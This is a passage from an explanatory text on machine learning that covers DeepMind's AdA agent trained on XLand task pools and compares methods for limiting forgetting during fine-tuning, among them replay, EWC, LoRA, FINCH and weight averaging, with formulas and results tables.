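*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) describes AdA, a DeepMind agent trained on a much broader set of tasks. AdA acts in XLand, a simulated 3D environment that can generate more than 10⁴⁰ tasks. Each task combines a world (a layout of terrain and objects) with a game (a goal and a set of rules). For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with other objects when the two come close together. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment. It gets several attempts at each task and remembers the earlier ones, but its weights do not change.

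The DeepMind team compared a pool of 200 million training tasks, made from 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games, with a pool of 25 billion, made from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games. They trained agents of two sizes on each pool for the same number of steps, then tested them on new tasks from the same distribution. Agents trained on the larger pool scored higher at both sizes, especially on the tasks they found hard. The gap was wider for the larger agent, which the team takes as a sign that large models overfit more easily to a small pool.

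The number of distinct worlds and games probably mattered more than the number of ways to combine them. Each agent trained for 25 billion steps and spent at least 2,250 steps on every task it practised, so it can have practised at most about 11 million tasks, far fewer than even the smaller pool contained. But that many tasks would use each world about 2,800 times on average in the smaller pool, and about 220 times in the larger one. An agent could therefore become familiar with individual worlds without repeating a whole task.

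This comparison mainly concerns the number of tasks, because both pools contained the same general kinds of world and game. In another experiment, the team changed the variety of the worlds. One pool combined 50,000 games with 4,000 different worlds. The other combined the same games with 5,000 starting arrangements of objects in a single empty room, so it had slightly more tasks.

Agents trained in the empty room improved with size only up to 42 million weights in the main network, and a larger one did worse, while agents trained in varied worlds kept improving up to at least 75 million. However, the two groups started by imitating different teachers, which could explain some of the difference. The team also tested each agent on tasks like the ones it trained on, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent trained in the empty room would do in a varied world.

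Agents that trained on tasks chosen at random from a large pool did much worse than agents that trained on tasks near the limit of their ability, because most random tasks were too easy or too hard to learn from. In the image experiments by Kumar and colleagues, however, giving more weight to hard tasks slightly lowered accuracy. Random image tasks probably vary less in difficulty, so there is less to gain from choosing among them.

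The team also tested AdA, trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks, on 30 hand-designed tasks. Its scores improved over repeated attempts about as quickly as human players' scores did. But it failed some tasks that people could solve, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so AdA had almost no practice with them.

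## Ways to specialise a model without narrowing it

A model that learns less from a new domain usually forgets less too, so a method may reduce forgetting only by weakening the training. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on facts about 200 fictional authors. A much lower learning rate reduced the average drop on four general tests from 9.6 points to 1.5, but accuracy on the new facts also fell, from 83.5% to 65.8%. A fair comparison of two methods therefore needs models that do equally well on the new task.

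### Replay and how much of it a model needs

Replay requires general data and some extra training steps. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured how much general data is enough. They pretrained models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights and fine-tuned them on twelve kinds of text, mixing in between 0% and 5% of pretraining data. Forgetting was the rise in loss on pretraining text, and this formula predicted it well:

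rise in loss = A D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of fine-tuning tokens and p is the share of pretraining data in the mixture. The other letters are constants the researchers fitted separately for each domain. Forgetting increases with the amount of fine-tuning data and decreases with model size. Adding a share p of pretraining data reduces forgetting as much as making the model 1 + Bp times larger. With p = 1%, that factor is about 92 for a set of mathematics exercises but only about 4 for Wikipedia.

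The table applies the published constants to the smallest model and 30 million fine-tuning tokens.

| Fine-tuning text | Rise in loss, no replay | Rise in loss, 1% replay |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics exercises | 1.82 | 0.12 |
| Computer code | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Legal text | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Wikipedia | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Bethune and colleagues conclude that replay, or mixing pretraining data into the new training data, is enough to prevent forgetting at a share of 1%. But by their formula, that share removes nearly all of the forgetting caused by training on mathematics exercises and about half of that caused by training on legal text. Replay barely affected how well the models learned the new domain, and one run used only about 600,000 pretraining tokens. If too few pretraining tokens are available, the model sees the same ones repeatedly and overfits them.

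These results measure loss rather than abilities, and the models are small. Bethune and colleagues also fine-tuned at a thirtieth of the highest learning rate used in pretraining, so 1% may not be enough at a higher rate.

Replay can even improve the new skill. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained models with 150 million weights on only 4 million tokens from a new domain. To match a model trained with the best amount of replay, a model without replay would have needed 1.87 times as much data for instruction following, 1.49 times as much for mathematics and 1.09 times as much for code. Replay helped most when the model had seen little of the new domain in pretraining, and it stopped helping when three quarters of the new data had already appeared in pretraining.

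Replay makes training longer. If a share ρ of the steps uses general data, the model needs 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps to see the same amount of new data, so a share of 75% makes training four times as long. Kotha and Liang tested replay on Llama models with 8 billion parameters. They didn't have the original pretraining data, so they used similar public text. Replay still raised success at navigating websites by up to 4.5% and accuracy on Basque questions by 2%.

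### Replay that the model writes itself

A language model can also generate its own replay data. *Forgetting in Language Models* reports that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, given only the marker that opens a text, wrote passages that resembled pretraining data, including a clinical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program.

They then fine-tuned the model on Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, with the loss

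L = L_new + λ KL(original ‖ new)

The KL divergence compares the two models' predictions on the generated passages, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty almost completely prevented forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. Applying the same penalty to public text from another model's training data worked equally well. But ordinary next-word training on that public text caused more forgetting than using no replay, possibly because the model then had to learn unfamiliar text as well as Verilog.

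Replay also helped when the researchers compared models at the same loss on the new data. With replay, a model learning Spanish could use a high learning rate and reach the target loss quickly without losing much English. Replay worked less well when a model had no spare capacity. After pretraining on 17,000 tokens per weight, a small model had to give up some English to improve its Spanish, while a model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight did not.

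### A penalty on changing important weights

Other methods limit how far the weights move, as raising Adam's ε does for the output embeddings of absent words. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, in 2017. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

(λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ*_i is the value of weight i after the old task, and F_i estimates how important that weight is to the old task by measuring how sensitive the predictions are to it, as in the diversity coefficient. EWC needs old data only once, to calculate F_i before the new training starts. F_i also approximates the curvature of the old loss along weight i, so with λ = 1 the penalty is roughly the quadratic formula for forgetting without the terms that link different weights.

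Without those terms, EWC can miss a solution that works for both tasks. In the earlier example with two weights, the model has learned task A at (0.5, 0.5), and task B requires the output 2 for the input (1, 0). Both weights have F = 1. With λ = 1, EWC stops at (1.25, 0.5), where each task has a loss of 0.28. Without the penalty, A's loss was 1.125. A penalty based on the full Hessian would let the weights move by equal and opposite amounts, and training would reach (2, −1), which solves both tasks.

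Simpler penalties treat all weights alike instead of estimating how important each one is. Prashant and colleagues tested what appears to be a penalty of this kind on Qwen3-4B. It cut the average drop in general performance from 9.6 points to 5.4, while accuracy on the new facts stayed at 83.5%.

### Low-rank updates

LoRA adds the product of two small trained matrices, B and A, to each original weight matrix W₀:

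W = W₀ + sBA

Here s is a fixed scale, B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is called the rank. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and r = 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Removing the added matrices restores the original model exactly, but the model can still forget while they are in use.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, on Llama-2-7B. After training on 20 billion tokens of Python code, the best LoRA model solved 22.4% of a set of programming problems and the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3%. On three general tests, the LoRA model averaged 61.7% and the fully fine-tuned model averaged 54.5%. After training on mathematical text, the general scores were almost equal, at 61.6% for LoRA and 61.3% for full fine-tuning, but LoRA's best mathematics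 score was 20.3%, compared with 29.3% for full fine-tuning.

When LoRA and full fine-tuning performed equally well on the new task in Biderman and colleagues' experiments, LoRA tended to forget less after training on code, and full fine-tuning after training on mathematics. However, they tested each method only at the learning rate where it learned best. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, tried a range of rates on GPT-2. For every LoRA model, they found a fully fine-tuned one that forgot less and learned at least as much, provided that fine-tuning used the same optimiser as pretraining. Full fine-tuning had the same advantage when Llama-2-7B was trained on mathematics.

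Lowering the learning rate doesn't always make full fine-tuning preserve as much of a model's general accuracy as LoRA does. In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026), full fine-tuning on satellite images reached 97.2% accuracy and kept 41.2% of CLIP's original accuracy on a general image test, while LoRA reached 95.2% and kept 86.4%. Even at the lowest of four learning rates, full fine-tuning kept only 55.0%.

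How much LoRA forgets also depends on its learning rate. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning when both did equally well on the new task, but could forget more at high learning rates. They traced much of LoRA's forgetting to strong new directions in the weight matrices, unlike any in the original model. In one model, shrinking these directions after training reduced forgetting by 33.3% and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared LoRA with five other methods that train few weights. LoRA forgot least in 9 of 12 settings, but in one of the other three it had an unusually high learning rate and forgot most.

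Studies disagree on whether LoRA reduces forgetting when a model is trained on several tasks in a row. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained a small language model on six tasks and merged LoRA's changes into the weights after each one. The model lost earlier skills faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, as the new directions accumulated. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite for BERT, an early language model, which forgot 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. But the fully fine-tuned model still ended with higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%, so the LoRA model must have learned much less in the first place.

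Developers can also combine LoRA with a penalty like EWC's. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) uses a sample of old data to estimate how important each weight is, then penalises LoRA more for changing the important ones. This kept about 4 points more accuracy on the old tasks than plain LoRA. A stronger penalty reduced forgetting further but also slowed or limited new learning. A broader sample of old data gave better protection.

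### Smaller steps when the loss is high

A model's loss on new data is usually highest at the start of fine-tuning, and large early errors can do damage, which is also the reason for training a new output layer first. Prashant and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much the old loss can rise in one step:

rise in old loss ≤ C₁η√L + C₂η²L

Here L is the loss on the current batch of new data, η is the learning rate, and C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the network. The proof has three steps:

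- The old loss cannot rise by more than the largest change in the log-probability of any old answer.
- For a small step, that change is at most proportional to the learning rate times the length of the gradient, plus a smaller squared term.
- The length of the gradient is at most proportional to √L.

Their method, FINCH, keeps this limit constant by setting

η = κ/√L

where κ is a constant. When the loss falls from 4 to 1, the learning rate doubles. In practice FINCH uses a running average of the loss and caps the learning rate.

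The limit is a worst case that does not depend on the old task, so it is the same whether the old and new gradients agree or conflict. It also assumes plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW. The case for FINCH therefore depends on its experimental results. The table shows accuracy on the invented authors and the average change on four general tests.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, new facts | Qwen3-4B, general tests | Llama-3-8B, new facts | Llama-3-8B, general tests |
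|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| Low learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| Penalty on weight changes | 83.5% | −5.4 | 82.8% | −6.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 | 82.0% | −5.3 |
| Average with original weights | 82.5% | −15.7 | 80.8% | −20.2 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

Models learned almost equally well with all of these methods except the low learning rate, and they lost the least with FINCH. The averages hide some losses, since Llama with FINCH dropped 4.2 points on HellaSwag but gained 2.2 on another test. Even with FINCH, Qwen's stated confidence became a worse guide to whether its answers were right, though less so than after ordinary fine-tuning.

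Prashant and colleagues chose the version of each competing method that did best on the new task. A slightly lower learning rate might have reduced forgetting considerably while lowering accuracy only a little, as it did for Liu, Wang and Zhang. The comparison also leaves out replay, because FINCH is meant for developers who have no old data.

### Averaging old and new weights

A developer can also fine-tune a model as usual and then average its weights with the original ones:

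θ = βθ_old + (1 − β)θ_new

Averaging the old and new weights needs only a copy of the original weights. In the two-weight example, an equal average of (0.5, 0.5) and (2, 0.5) is (1.25, 0.5), the same point EWC reached with λ = 1. Averaging is therefore also a compromise between the tasks, and a larger β preserves more of the old model and less of the new learning.

The most favourable results come from medicine. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained eight Qwen models on German medical text, then merged each with its original version by averaging the two sets of weights along an arc instead of a straight line. The table shows average scores on five general tests. The score for the original Qwen2.5 3B is 50.2, the average of its five published scores, because the printed average of 41.8 doesn't match them.

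| Model | Original | After medical training | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 26.4 | 26.0 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.2 | 40.1 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.2 | 49.6 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.9 | 62.3 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 30.3 | 29.8 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 45.0 | 45.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 60.3 | 59.7 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 66.1 | 66.5 | 67.1 |

None of the merged models had a lower average than its original. But medical training alone never lowered the average by more than about 1.1 points, so there was little forgetting for merging to reverse. Merging helped most in mathematics, where Qwen3 4B fell from 71.2% to 57.9% after medical training and rose to 72.2% after merging. Qwen3 8B recovered only part of its loss. The general tests were also in German, so practice with German text may have hidden some forgetting. Doll and colleagues also found that one merged model,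 Qwen2.5 0.5B, avoided forgetting but scored slightly below its original even on medical questions.

Averaging did far worse in the experiments with invented authors, where it roughly doubled the general loss. Harmon and colleagues also found that merging does not reliably reduce forgetting. One possible reason is that averaging two good sets of weights can produce a bad one. For example, if the product of two weights must be 1, then (0.5, 2) and (2, 0.5) both work, but their average, (1.25, 1.25), has a product of about 1.56. A bad average is less likely when fine-tuning has changed the weights only slightly, which may be why merging worked for the medical models.

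Averaging weights during training can work better than averaging them once at the end, because further training can then repair some of the damage that averaging does to the new skill. In *Forget About It*, Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics and then on law, periodically averaging its weights with those of the mathematics model during the law training. This gave the same mathematics score as a single average at the end, and accuracy on law was 1.95 points higher. It was only slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning at a well-chosen low learning rate.

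Kleiman and colleagues also compared averaging with replay on a series of four text-classification tasks. With the 1.7-billion-weight model, averaging scored 78.4%, replay 78.8% and the two together 79.8%. When they trained a 14-billion-weight model with LoRA, averaging scored 79.9% and replay 78.6%, but at smaller sizes methods that included replay could score higher.

### Meta-training a model to retain what it learns

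Lookahead, one of the averaging methods that Kleiman and colleagues tested, moves a slow copy of the weights part of the way towards the trained ones and resumes training from there. Reptile uses the same update for meta-learning. Meta-training can also target forgetting directly by including retention in the query loss.

*Meta-Learning Representations for Continual Learning* (Khurram Javed and Martha White, 2019) describes a way to train a network's earlier layers to produce features that cause less interference when the last layers learn one task at a time. In the inner loop, the last layers learn from a stream of tasks. The outer loop then measures the loss on all those tasks together and adjusts the earlier layers to reduce it.

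In the two-weight example, such features could turn A's input, (1, 1), into (1, 0) and B's input, (1, 0), into (0, 1). The new inputs are at right angles, so training on B no longer changes the output for A. But the same features turn a third input, (0, 1), into (1, −1), which overlaps with both. Before meta-training, (0, 1) was at right angles to B's input, so training on it could not change the output for B, but now it can. Learned resistance to forgetting can therefore also be specialised to the tasks used in meta-training.

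Javed and White meta-trained their network on some of the handwritten characters in the Omniglot collection, then tested it on sequences of new ones. *Learning to Continually Learn* (Beaulieu et al., 2020) added a second network that switches parts of the first on and off, and extended the test to sequences of 600 characters. These results show that resistance to forgetting carries over to new classes, but not whether it carries over to a new domain, such as X-rays. To test that, researchers would need to train a network meta-trained on characters on a series of X-ray tasks, and compare its forgetting with that of an ordinarily pretrained network that reaches the same accuracy on each new task.

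### Preserving old abilities and adding new ones

Methods that prevent forgetting can only preserve what a model has already learned. Suppose a model was meta-trained on tasks of the form y = ax₁ + bx₂ in which b was always 1, and it stored that value. Replaying the old tasks would reinforce b = 1, and elastic weight consolidation (EWC) would penalise any change to it. If a new task needs b = −1, and the penalty is as steep as the new loss, training stops at b = 0, which is wrong for both the old tasks and the new one.

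To become more general, the model needs training tasks in which b varies. Replay can then keep it accurate on the old tasks while it learns to infer b from the support set. A model with enough capacity can do both, because the support set shows which value of b applies.

In the invented bird example, perfect protection against forgetting would have kept the bird-trained copy at its original 60% on X-ray tasks, but it could not have added the 10 points that the other copy gained from training on many domains.
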